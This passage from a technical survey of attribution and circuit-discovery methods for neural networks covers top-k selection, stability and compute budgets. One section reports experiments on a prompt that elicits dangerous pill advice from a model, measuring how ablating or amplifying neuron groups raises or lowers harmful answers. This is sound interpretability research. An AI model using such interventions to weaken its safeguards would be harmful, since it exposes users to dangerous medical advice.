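One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the profiles from the descriptions alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. On eight groups that people had already identified, the automatic descriptions scored 0.774 for input attribution and 0.812 for output contribution, compared with 0.779 and 0.648 for a human expert. The comparison favours the automatic system, because Arora and colleagues used the same score to pick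 the best of its 20 attempts. Even a perfect score would only mean that a description matches the gradients.

The interventions are again the last step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without a group related to naming capitals, the model answered "Texas" instead.

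Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that can make the model give dangerous advice about pills. For each group of neurons, they calculated the correlation between its attribution and the rate of harmful answers across more than 150 variants of the prompt, for which the harmful rates were known. They then set the group to zero or doubled it on the original prompt and generated 50 answers each time.

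| Group's label | Correlation with harmful rate | Harmful answers, group at zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The intervention agrees with the correlation for the first two groups but has the opposite effect from what the correlation suggests for the other three. The group labelled "medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, but the harmful answers disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched it off. The correlation covers many prompts and the intervention only one, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Setting a group to zero can also damage the model more broadly, and 21% of the answers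 were incoherent without the first group. Still, someone who relied on the label and the correlation would have wrongly predicted the intervention's effect for three of the five groups.

### Testing the link back to the input

The methods intervene at different points, but none tests the whole path from the input through the hidden unit to the output.

| Method | How it finds important hidden units | How it links them to the input |
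|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM, CexCNN, SUNY-filter | intervention on channels or filters | position of the activation |
| Score-CAM, SUNY-feature | intervention on the image | position of the activation |
| Ahmad and colleagues | intervention on connections | position of the filter response |
| CODEC | gradients, then intervention on channels | gradients |
| ADAG | gradients, then intervention on neurons | gradients |

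Score-CAM and SUNY-feature mask the image but record only the class score, so they can show that a region matters but not that it matters through a particular channel. The position of an activation also doesn't reliably show which part of the image caused it, because a cell in a late layer responds to a much larger area of the image than the square it covers on the map.

Gradients can fail to trace a hidden unit's effect to the input even when that effect is clear. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂, and the output is y = 5h − 2x₁. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, h is 1.1 and y is 1.5. Setting h to zero lowers y by 5.5. The next table shows the effect of setting each input to zero, first with h free to change and then with h held at 1.1.

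| Input | Gradient times input, for h | Change in h | Change in y | Change in y with h held fixed | Change passing through h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 | +4 | −5 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

x₁ accounts for most of the unit's activation, but the gradient map assigns all the attribution to x₂ because the gradient of h with respect to x₁ is zero at the actual value. The change in y alone would not reveal x₁'s contribution to h, since x₁ also lowers y directly, which offsets most of its effect through h.

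A researcher can check the second stage with the same steps:

1. Replace an input feature that scores high on the map, and record the change in the hidden unit and in the output.
2. Replace the feature again while holding the hidden unit at its original value.
3. Subtract the second change in the output from the first. The difference is the part that passes through the unit.
4. Do the same for some features with low scores, to find inputs that the map missed.

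For the violin modes, this test would mean painting over the shiny wood and measuring whether the mode's channels respond less. The pill experiments come closer because they did change the wording of the prompts. Arora and colleagues found that the second group of neurons in the table responds to the word "ridiculous". Replacing only that word, with and without the group held at its original activation, would show how much of the word's effect on the harmful answers passes through those neurons.

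## Selecting the top k components

Most explanations present a short list of components rather than a score for every one, so the researcher has to use the scores to choose a set. The obvious way is to keep the components with the highest individual scores, but these don't always make the best group.

The joint effect of a set is the change in output score when every member is at 1 and every other component is at 0. If the full state is the real input, the joint effect is the part of the score change that remains when the researcher keeps the set and replaces every other component. In the eight-component example, moving all eight components from 0 to 1 changes the score by 10.7, so a set with a joint effect of 5 restores 47% of that change.

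### Where to draw the line

Four rules are common. With the exact effects of the eight components as scores, they give four different sets:

| Rule | Set | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| The three highest scores | 2, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Every score of at least 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7.5 |
| The highest scores that make up 80% of the summed scores | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 6.5 |
| The smallest set that restores 80% of the output | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 | 9.5 |

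A fixed k makes explanations easy to compare but gives simple and complicated prompts the same number of components. A threshold adapts to the prompt, but its meaning depends on the units of the output score. A cutoff set as a share of the summed scores has no units, but the sum counts the substitutes 4 and 5 twice and leaves out 7 and 8. The set in the third row has 88% of the summed scores but restores only 61% of the output.

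Only the last rule tests the whole set, but the researcher still has to find that set. Adding components in order of their exact effects would not restore 80% of the output until all eight were included, because components 7 and 8 come last.

Selecting the top k components also requires a rule for ties. Integrated gradients ranks component 2 first and gives components 1, 7 and 8 the same score of 1.5. With k = 3, the selected set could be {2, 7, 8}, which has a joint effect of 6, or {1, 2, 7} or {1, 2, 8}, which each have a joint effect of 4.5. Sorting software may break the tie by the order in which the components are stored. Testing all three sets would take three extra runs and show which is best.

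Ranking components of different sizes together tends to favour the large ones. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a selected circuit. A researcher mainly interested in attention heads could rank the heads separately.

### Signed or absolute scores

Some components work against the model's answer and have negative scores. Suppose four components have effects of +5 (A), +4 (B), −4.5 (C) and +1.5 (D), and their combined effect is the sum, 6.

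| k | Highest signed scores | Output restored | Highest absolute scores | Output restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 83% | A | 83% |
| 2 | A, B | 150% | A, C | 8% |
| 3 | A, B, D | 175% | A, B, C | 75% |
| 4 | all | 100% | all | 100% |

Signed ranking selects the components that support the answer, and can restore more than the original output because it leaves out those that oppose it. Absolute ranking is meant to select a circuit that behaves like the whole network, but at k = 2 one of the components it selects cancels nearly all of the other's effect. Neither ranking selects {A, D}, which restores 108% of the original output.

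Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) studied how to select the edges of a circuit separately from how to score them. As a compromise, they reserve a fixed share of the k places for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score. For GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task, this reduced the average distance from full restoration from 0.041 to 0.022 on validation data. But for Gemma-2 on a set of easy science questions, it increased the distance from 0.042 to 0.055. The best share also differed between tasks, so it needs tuning.

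An edge's score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. This happened for 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on the John-and-Mary task when Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten samples. They therefore use bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the prompts with replacement, and keep an edge only if a confidence interval for its score excludes a band around zero.

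The published interval is probably too narrow because it divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of samples, although that standard deviation already measures the uncertainty of the score. If an edge has an average score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 over ten samples, the published formula gives an interval from 0.008 to 0.032. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.019 to 0.059, so the sign of the score is uncertain. The filter may still be useful for ranking edges by stability, but not as a test at the 95% level.

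### Averaging before or after selection

With many prompts, the researcher can average the scores and select once, or select on each prompt and keep the components selected most often. Suppose component A scores 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, while component B scores 0.9 on every prompt. With k = 1, the first method selects A because its average is higher (1 compared with 0.9), and the second selects B because it scores higher on nine prompts out of ten.

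Averaging first therefore suits questions about the total effect over a dataset, while voting suits questions about a typical prompt. Voting doesn't guarantee a set of a particular size, and a strict rule, such as requiring components to rank in the top 10% on every prompt, can leave almost none.

Both approaches can mislead if the prompts are of different kinds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, so it selects a circuit for each template separately. Averaging over templates could produce a set of components that describes none of them well.

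### Choosing a set by re-measuring

Even perfect individual scores can give a poor set. For k = 3 in the eight-component example:

| Method | Set | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient estimates | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Largest exact effects | 2, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Best of all 56 possible sets | 1, 2, 4 | 6.5 |

The exact effects lead to the wrong set because 4 and 5 are substitutes. Once the set contains 4, adding 5 gains nothing.

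Greedy selection deals with this by measuring the remaining components again after every choice:

1. Component 2 has the largest effect, 3, so it enters first.
2. With component 2 in place, 4 and 5 each add 2. Suppose the researcher takes 4.
3. Component 5 now adds 0 and component 1 adds 1.5, so 1 enters.

Greedy selection finds the best set of three with 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 measurements. The reduction in measurements is much larger in real networks. GPT-2's 144 attention heads form roughly 10²⁴ sets of 20, but greedy selection needs only 2,690 measurements.

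For k = 4, greedy selection adds component 3 and reaches a joint effect of 7.5. The best set, {2, 4, 7, 8}, has a joint effect of 8. Components 7 and 8 are complements, meaning they add more together than separately. Each adds 0 until the other is in the set, so a method that adds one component at a time gains nothing by picking either one first.

Starting from the full state and removing the least important component each time has the opposite weakness. It removes 5 (or 4), then 6, 3 and 1, which leaves the best set of four. But it then removes 4, leaving {2, 7, 8}, which has a joint effect of 6 rather than 6.5. A researcher with enough compute should run the search in both directions and compare the results at the chosen k.

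Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible joint effect if adding a component never lowers the score and the gain from adding it never grows as the set gets larger. The second condition holds for substitutes but not for complements. If the last term of F were 300t₇t₈, greedy selection would still reach 7.5 with four components, while the best set of four would reach 305.

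Testing likely complements in pairs would help. The random-subset test from the screening section could suggest which pairs to try, since it gives components 7 and 8 nonzero scores. For components that form a chain, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a method by Brunello and colleagues that intervenes on one whole path from input to output at a time, so the components in the chain share a score.

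Maximising the sum of individual scores more effectively doesn't solve the problem. Nikankin and colleagues used integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest possible sum of edge scores. In early tests, their circuits had a much higher sum than those from the usual algorithm, which builds the circuit backwards from the output, but were not much more faithful. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate scores. Interactions are probably another reason, because even with exact effects, the set of three with the highest sum in the example, {2, 4, 5}, is not the best set.

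### A network that selects image patches

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, describe an early method that optimises a whole set. They train a second network, the selector, to choose k patches of each image. It looks for the patches with the greatest causal strength, which they define as

H(output | other patches) − H(output | all patches),

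where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This definition assumes that the patches don't influence one another. The second term is the same for every selection, so the best patches are those whose removal leaves the classifier most uncertain. At each training step:

1. The selector gives every patch a score.
2. Random noise and a softmax turn the scores into a nearly all-or-nothing choice of k patches that still has gradients.
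3. The classifier runs on the image with those patches set to zero.
4. Gradient descent changes the selector to make the original prediction less likely.

The last step doesn't quite match the definition. Uncertainty is greatest when the classifier is undecided, but the training loss keeps falling if the classifier becomes confident in a different class.

Panda and colleagues train by removing the selected patches but test mainly by keeping only those patches. The best set to remove can differ from the best set to keep. In the eight-component example, removing {1, 2, 7} lowers the full score by 7.5, and no other set of three lowers it by more. Keeping only {1, 2, 7} gives a score of 4.5, while keeping only {1, 2, 4} gives 6.5.

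The method still did well on simple images. Given only 4 of 49 patches of a handwritten 3 or 8, the classifier made the same prediction as on the whole image 95.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for L2X, an earlier selector that maximises information about the prediction, and 86.8% for a plain gradient map. On photographs of birds and trucks, keeping 20% of the pixels preserved only 60.0% of the predictions, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

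A trained selector explains a new image in a single pass, but it works for only one value of k. The researcher has to retrain it to get a larger or smaller explanation.

### Greedy PIG

Greedy selection can also use attributions, which avoids measuring every remaining component in each round. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) computes integrated gradients, selects the highest-scoring features, fixes them at their actual values and computes integrated gradients again for the rest.

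In the eight-component example, component 2 enters first, and 1, 7 and 8 then tie at 1.5. Suppose 7 enters next. The slope for component 8, 3t₇, then equals 3 along the whole path, so the score of 8 doubles to 3 and it enters third. Component 1 follows. Components 3, 4 and 5 then tie at 1, and if 4 enters, the score of 5 drops to 0. The resulting set of five, {1, 2, 4, 7, 8}, has a joint effect of 9.5, the highest possible. Greedy selection with exact measurements reaches only 7.7 with five components because it never finds the complements.

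The method can also go wrong, depending on how the tie is broken. If component 1 enters before component 7, the set of three is {1, 2, 7}, with a joint effect of only 4.5. The scores are also harder to interpret than ordinary integrated gradients. Component 8 enters third, after component 7, but has a higher score (3), so the researcher should report the order of selection as well as the scores.

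Axiotis and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between a feature's integrated gradient and the effect of adding that feature alone. The limit is half of the largest total interaction between any one feature and all the others. In the example, the limit is 1.5, and the difference reaches it for components 7 and 8. Axiotis and colleagues also show that exact copies of a feature get the same integrated gradient, so copies of one important feature can fill the top k. Fixing one copy reduces the scores of the others to zero.

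A version that takes less compute uses one gradient per round instead of gradients along a whole path. In the example, it selects components 3, 4 and 1, which have a joint effect of 4.5. It avoids the substitute, component 5, but it can't select component 2, because that component's slope at the start is zero regardless of what else is in the set.

In tests on 1,466 ImageNet images, Axiotis and colleagues kept the highest-scoring colour values and turned the rest grey. Averaged over all numbers of kept values, the probability of the original class was 0.85 with Greedy PIG and 0.26 with integrated gradients, for the same number of gradient calls. This test closely matches what Greedy PIG optimises. A small set of pixels can even make the classifier more confident than the whole image does, so Axiotis and colleagues also offer a version designed to reproduce the probabilities of all classes.

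Other tests showed smaller gains. In grids of four photographs, Greedy PIG placed most of the top-scoring values on the right photograph in 83% of cases, compared with 66% for integrated gradients, but the test used only 25 grids. New advertising models trained on the ten highest-scoring columns of a table had a prediction loss of 0.463 with Greedy PIG and 0.464 with integrated gradients.

### Matryoshka Attribution

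Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns one ranking for all values of k. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each selected set contains all the smaller ones. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a number k at random between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components, and draw a prompt pair.
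2. Turn the scores into a soft mask with one value αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each component. The values add up to k.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but set each component to αᵢ × (the value it computes) + (1 − αᵢ) × (its value on the contrasting prompt). Later components compute their values from the altered earlier ones.
4. Calculate the output score, for example the logit difference.
5. Use one backward pass to change all the scores in the direction that increases the output score.

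The mask in step 2 is a sigmoid top-k:

αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ + c)),

where sᵢ is the component's score and c is the same for all components. The program finds c by repeatedly halving an interval until the mask values add up to k. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| k | c | Mask values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.89 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.13, 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.95, 0.87, 0.71, 0.47 | 3 |

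Each component's mask value rises with k, but the ranking of the components never changes. If training spreads the scores to 20, 10, 0 and −10, the mask for k = 2 becomes almost exactly 1, 1, 0 and 0. The final explanation uses a hard mask, which keeps the top k components and replaces the rest completely.

The scores change in proportion to

αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) × (eᵢ − ē).

Here eᵢ is the slope of the output score as component i moves towards its original value, and ē is a weighted average of these slopes over all components. The factor αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) is largest when αᵢ is 0.5, so training concentrates on components near the boundary of the current top k. Because ē is subtracted, a component moves up only if restoring it helps more than restoring an average one.

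Because many components are partly in place at each step, the slopes reflect interactions between components. In the eight-component example, components 4 and 5 are substitutes. Suppose α₄ is 0.6 and α₅ is 0.4. The slope is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 for component 4 and 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 for component 5, so α₄ moves further ahead. Components 7 and 8 are complements. If α₇ is 0.6 and α₈ is 0.4, the slopes are 1.2 for component 7 and 1.8 for component 8, so α₈ catches up. Training therefore tends to separate substitutes and bring complements together, as a good set requires.

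### The link to integrated gradients

In the first training step, all scores are 0, so every mask value equals t = k/N. All components are then the same fraction of the way along their paths, as in integrated gradients. Choosing k randomly therefore samples a point on this path. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected scores after one step are proportional to integrated gradients with the average subtracted and with more weight on the middle of the path. The weight is 6t(1 − t), which comes from the factor αᵢ(1 − αᵢ).

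All slopes in the eight-component example are linear, so this weighting changes nothing, and the first step gives the components the same ranking as integrated gradients. Later steps rank them differently because the mask values are no longer equal.

Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each update and can discard its size, keeping only its direction. Arora and colleagues had to raise Adam's epsilon setting from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² to avoid this for neurons and other small components.

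The distribution of k matters too. With 14,336 neurons and all values of k equally likely, only 0.7% of the steps would use a k of 100 or less. Arora and colleagues also tried a distribution that favours small values, which would raise that share to about 48%. This produced better small circuits but slightly worse results over all sizes, so it is probably the better choice for someone who wants a top-ten list.

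Adding the same number to every score leaves the mask unchanged, so the scores have no fixed total. The method is therefore not complete in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues, so their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it. The method is still unsuitable for questions about small changes to an input, because it learns from replacements with values from another prompt.

### The limits of one ranking

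No single ranking can give the best set for every k in the eight-component example. The best set of three contains component 1, and the best set of four doesn't. Two rankings have the highest average joint effect over all k:

| Ranking | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 7, 8, 3, 6, 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 8, 1, 3, 6, 5 | 5 | 8 | 9.5 |

Someone who needs exactly four components might therefore do better with a method trained for that size.

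This may not be a serious problem in practice. Arora and colleagues also trained two older masking methods separately at several sizes. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller set also appeared in the larger one with one method, and 90% with the other. These methods don't necessarily find the best sets, but this overlap suggests that a nested ranking loses little on the tasks tested.

Training with soft masks may also overvalue component 3, which adds more partway along its path than at the end. When Arora and colleagues used hard masks during training and soft ones only for the gradients, the results were slightly worse for whole components but slightly better for edges. The soft version leads a standard benchmark for finding circuits, but a researcher should still measure the joint effect of the final set with a hard mask.

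### How stable the selected sets are

A useful explanation should not change much when the researcher uses different prompts from the same task. The usual measure of this is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average index of 0.561 between circuits from bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that index share about 72 edges. Circuits were less stable in larger models. Gradient estimates of edge effects also varied more, relative to their average, than exact effects did, so the top k edges may be less stable when ranked by gradient estimates than by exact effects.

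Better scoring can help somewhat. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compares CEAP, a variant of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), to EAP-IG itself on four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable across samples as EAP-IG's and about as faithful.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) separates edges that recur across groups of inputs from edges specific to one group. When the experiment was repeated with new random draws, the shared edges were much more stable than the specific ones, which appeared in only one or two of three draws. An edge that seems to handle one kind of prompt may therefore be an accident of the sample, so researchers should repeat the selection before interpreting the edge.

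The size of the components makes an even larger difference. Li and Subramani measured what share of the components that integrated gradients selected on one prompt were also selected on at least half of the task's prompts. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for individual neurons. In a model with 229,376 neurons, that would be about 900 of the 22,900 selected on each prompt.

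A set can be stable without being specific to the task. When Li and Subramani removed a task's own heads and blocks, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they removed the set for another task. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A researcher who chooses heads and blocks because they give consistent results may therefore select components that the model needs for almost every task.

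Methods that learn their scores can also give different results with different random seeds. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka Attribution with three seeds and found similar benchmark results on most tasks. But on one set of difficult science questions, one seed scored 2.99 while the average of the three was 2.50. They compared the scores of the selected sets but not which components the sets contained, so seeds with similar scores could still have selected different components.

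### Reporting an unstable boundary

Low overlap has two possible explanations, which should be reported differently. The network may contain substitutes, so that several sets of components work equally well, or the data may be too noisy to show which components near the cutoff belong in the top k. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* could not rule out either explanation. However, its bootstrap circuits were less faithful than those from other resampling methods, so substitutes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

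A researcher can often tell the two apart by repeating the selection on resampled prompts and counting how often each component enters the set. If the per-prompt scores are already on file, this needs no further runs of the model, although greedy and learned methods have to repeat their search. For k = 3 in the eight-component example, 100 repetitions might give these invented counts:

| Component | Times selected |
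|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 |
| 4 | 52 |
| 5 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 |

The sets {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5} have a Jaccard index of only 0.5, but each has a joint effect of 6.5, and so does {1, 2, 4, 5}. Components 4 and 5 are therefore substitutes, and the researcher should report "components 1 and 2, and either 4 or 5". If including both had raised the joint effect to 8.5, they would not be substitutes, and the researcher should either increase k or list both as borderline.

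These joint effects should be measured on prompts that were not used in the selection. Reporting the joint effect of the stable components alone, here 4.5, also helps readers see how much of the result depends on the uncertain ones.

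## Keeping the cost within a budget

Checking, correcting and selecting scores all use patched runs, so it helps to count them before starting. Suppose a researcher is studying one behaviour of a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 prompt pairs. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as in Nanda's estimate, the 1,024 heads require the following work:

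| Approach | Passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 400 forward, 200 backward | 800 |
| Attribution patching, then 50 exact checks per prompt | the same 600, plus 10,000 patched runs | 10,800 |
| Patching every head | 400 forward, plus 204,800 patched runs | 205,200 |

Screening reduces the compute needed for the analysis by a factor of about 19. The checks account for 93% of the remaining compute, so a better estimate is worthwhile if it replaces enough of them. GradDrop, which AtP* uses to correct for cancelling effects, takes one backward pass per layer, or 32 per prompt here. The same compute could run 64 more checks, which is probably the better use of it when there are only 1,024 heads. If the analysis covered millions of neurons, 64 more checks would reach almost none of them, while GradDrop would improve the estimates for all.

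Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the *x* most important components. Even with a perfect ranking, verification takes *x* checks. If finding the top ten heads takes 50 checks, errors in the ranking account for 40 of them.

### Forward, backward and second-derivative passes

A forward pass takes about 2PT arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. A backward pass in training takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. Attribution needs only the activation gradients, so skipping the weight gradients can save up to half the operations in the backward pass.

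Running time isn't always proportional to these counts. Timings in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) imply that a backward pass through Llama-3.1-8B took roughly four times as long as a forward pass.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A forward pass can discard a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, unless a backward pass will need them later. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,024 attention heads produce about 4 billion attention weights, which alone take up 8 GB in 16-bit precision. Software such as FlashAttention avoids storing them all by recomputing them in small blocks.

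A second-derivative pass also has to keep the intermediate values of the backward pass. Fast attention software often doesn't support second derivatives, so the researcher has to use a slower version that stores the full table of attention weights. This may help explain why one Hessian-vector product took as long as 15 exact measurements in the test on Qwen3-8B described earlier.

### Batching and reusing computation

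Batching is the easiest way to save time because it doesn't change what the researcher measures. The researcher copies one prompt many times and runs the copies together, patching a different head in each. This takes as many arithmetic operations as separate runs, but the processor loads the model's weights only once per batch and spends less time idle. In the Gemma-2-9B experiments described earlier, batched runs covered roughly 115 to 270 neurons per second. Larger batches help until the processor is fully occupied or the memory is full.

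The researcher can also save computation by skipping the layers before the intervention, since patching a head in layer 20 cannot change layers 1 to 19. The researcher stores each layer's input during the original run and starts the patched run from layer 20. For heads spread evenly over 32 layers, the average run then computes 16.5 layers, so patching all 1,024 heads takes as much computation as 528 full runs. If each batch contains heads from only one layer, all its runs can start at that layer.

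Computation can be saved in a similar way along the text, because in most language models a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. A change in the middle of a prompt therefore leaves all earlier activations unchanged. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this to score the sentences or paragraphs of a document that a model reads before answering a question. It removes one passage at a time and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls, which is called leave-one-out attribution. Reusing the stored values for the text before the removed passage avoids half of the computation in theory. In practice, the method ran about 1.6 times as fast, and the scores were the same apart from rounding errors.

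### Scoring groups first

The remaining savings are approximations. Liu and colleagues score whole paragraphs, keep the most important ones and then score only the sentences in those. For a document of 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs:

1. Removing each paragraph takes ten runs on 36 sentences, or 360 sentences of reading.
2. The researcher keeps the two highest-scoring paragraphs and discards the other eight.
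3. Removing each of the eight remaining sentences takes eight runs on seven sentences, or 56 sentences.

The total is 416 sentences, compared with 40 × 39 = 1,560 for scoring every sentence in the full document, so the method is 3.75 times as fast. With n sentences in groups of H, and a fraction β of the groups kept, the speedup is

H(n − 1) / ((β²H + 1)n − βH − H).

For long documents it approaches H if the number of groups kept stays the same.

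The method assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from several Wikipedia passages, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the paragraph effects and the sums. Only a few sentences had large effects, and they probably account for much of this correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the assumption holds for groups of sentences with small effects.

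The assumption can fail for internal components that interact or cancel each other, as in the block patching described earlier. A group score would detect a pair like components 7 and 8, but it could miss two important components with opposite effects.

### Ranking with a smaller model

A smaller model can also produce the shortlist. Liu and colleagues gave the 70B model's answer to smaller Llama models and measured how removing each sentence changed the answer's probability. On HotpotQA, an 8B model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70B model's scores, and a 1B model's scores had a correlation of 0.88.

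The researcher can use the small model's scores directly or rescore the top sentences with the large model. For the same document of 40 sentences, the formulas in *AttriBoT* give these costs, before any reuse of computation:

| Method | Cost, in sentences read by the 70B model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model on every sentence | 1,560 | 1 |
| 8B model, then 70B on the top ten | 268 | 5.8 |
| 1B model, then 70B on the top ten | 112 | 13.9 |
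| 1B model only | 22 | 70 |

Rescoring corrects the scores of the sentences on the shortlist but can't recover sentences the small model left out. The 8B model's top ten contained 85% of the sentences with unusually large effects in the 70B model. A researcher who needs the other 15% has to use a longer shortlist.

Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out attribution more than 300 times as fast by combining a small model, grouping and stored computation. Scoring the document then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. Accuracy fell as speed increased, but the results were still closer to the 70B model's scores than those of most other methods that used a similar amount of computation. One exception was adding up attention weights, which worked surprisingly well for Qwen 2.5 72B.

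These results cover questions whose answers depend on a few passages in a document, and may not carry over to tasks where many passages each contribute a little. The small model should also come from the same family as the large one, since using Mistral 7B to rank sentences for Llama 70B gave somewhat worse results. The approach works only for inputs, which both models share, because an attention head in the 1B model has no obvious counterpart in the 70B model.

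### Fitting a surrogate to random ablations

Removing many parts at once can give information about all of them in each run. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to the results of random removals:

1. Remove each passage of the document with probability ½.
2. Run the model and record the probability p of its original answer. Convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
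3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Find one weight per passage, plus a constant, so that adding the weights of the passages still present predicts the recorded values.

The weights are the attribution scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses Lasso, a regression method that penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. This works if only a few passages matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true for summaries and answers to questions. With 32 runs, ContextCite did as well as or better than attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out on three datasets and two models.

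The surrogate also assumes that effects are additive. If they aren't, each weight is an average over many combinations of passages. With unlimited runs and no penalty, the weights in the eight-component example would equal the integrated gradients rather than the exact effects.

Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation, but they measured accuracy against leave-one-out scores, which AttriBoT is designed to approximate. ContextCite estimates the average effect of a passage when about half of the others are missing, so the test favours AttriBoT. Tests that remove passages at random favour ContextCite because they are closer to what it estimates.

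ContextCite's advantage over leave-one-out also depends on the document's length. Its random removals halve the text but leave little stored computation to reuse, because the first removed passage is usually near the beginning. The next table assumes that leave-one-out reuses stored computation and that all passages have the same length.

| Passages in the document | Leave-one-out: passages processed | ContextCite, 32 runs: passages processed |
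|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 320 |
| 41 | 820 | 656 |
| 98 | 4,753 | 1,568 |

The costs are equal at 33 passages. Below that, leave-one-out is cheaper and measures each effect exactly.

### Predicting ablations from attention

A ContextCite surrogate explains only one answer. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns a formula that works for new documents and answers. It gives each attention head a coefficient θ, and the score of a passage is

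score = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to the passage in head h),

summed over all heads. A head that reliably attends to the passages the model uses gets a large coefficient. Simply averaging the heads gave poor results for the small language model Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that needed many ablations for every answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. After this training, a new explanation needs no ablations and takes less than half the time of a forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

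AT2 learns by maximising the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of removing passages. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change this correlation, so the scores rank the passages but don't predict how much the output will change. Removing the top few passages and measuring the change in the output gives the size of the effect.

### When training pays off

If training costs T and reduces the cost of an explanation from c to c′, it pays off after T/(c − c′) explanations. For AT2, with T = 64,000 and c′ = 0.5 forward passes, the break-even points are:

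| Alternative | Forward passes per explanation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite with 32 ablations | 32 | 2,032 explanations |
| Leave-one-out with 98 passages | 98 | 656 explanations |
| ContextCite with 256 ablations | 256 | 250 explanations |

These figures assume that all passes take equally long. If the training documents are much shorter than the ones to be explained, training starts to save time overall sooner.

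For a single explanation, trained coefficients are worth using only if they already exist. For many explanations of one task, the researcher can use the formula directly. Where GUIDED-AP's corrections work, they have a similar break-even point, estimated at 500 to 2,700 prompts.

When the task changes each time, it matters whether a method's training carries over. AT2 did about equally well whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general collection, so one round of training can work for many tasks. Each new model still needs its own training. GUIDED-AP learns residuals for one task, so a new task would need new measurements.

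### The training cost of learned masks

Learned masks, such as Matryoshka Attribution, also need training, but it can take fewer passes than repeated gradient scoring. Arora and colleagues used these numbers of backward passes per task:

| Method | Examples | Backward passes per example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
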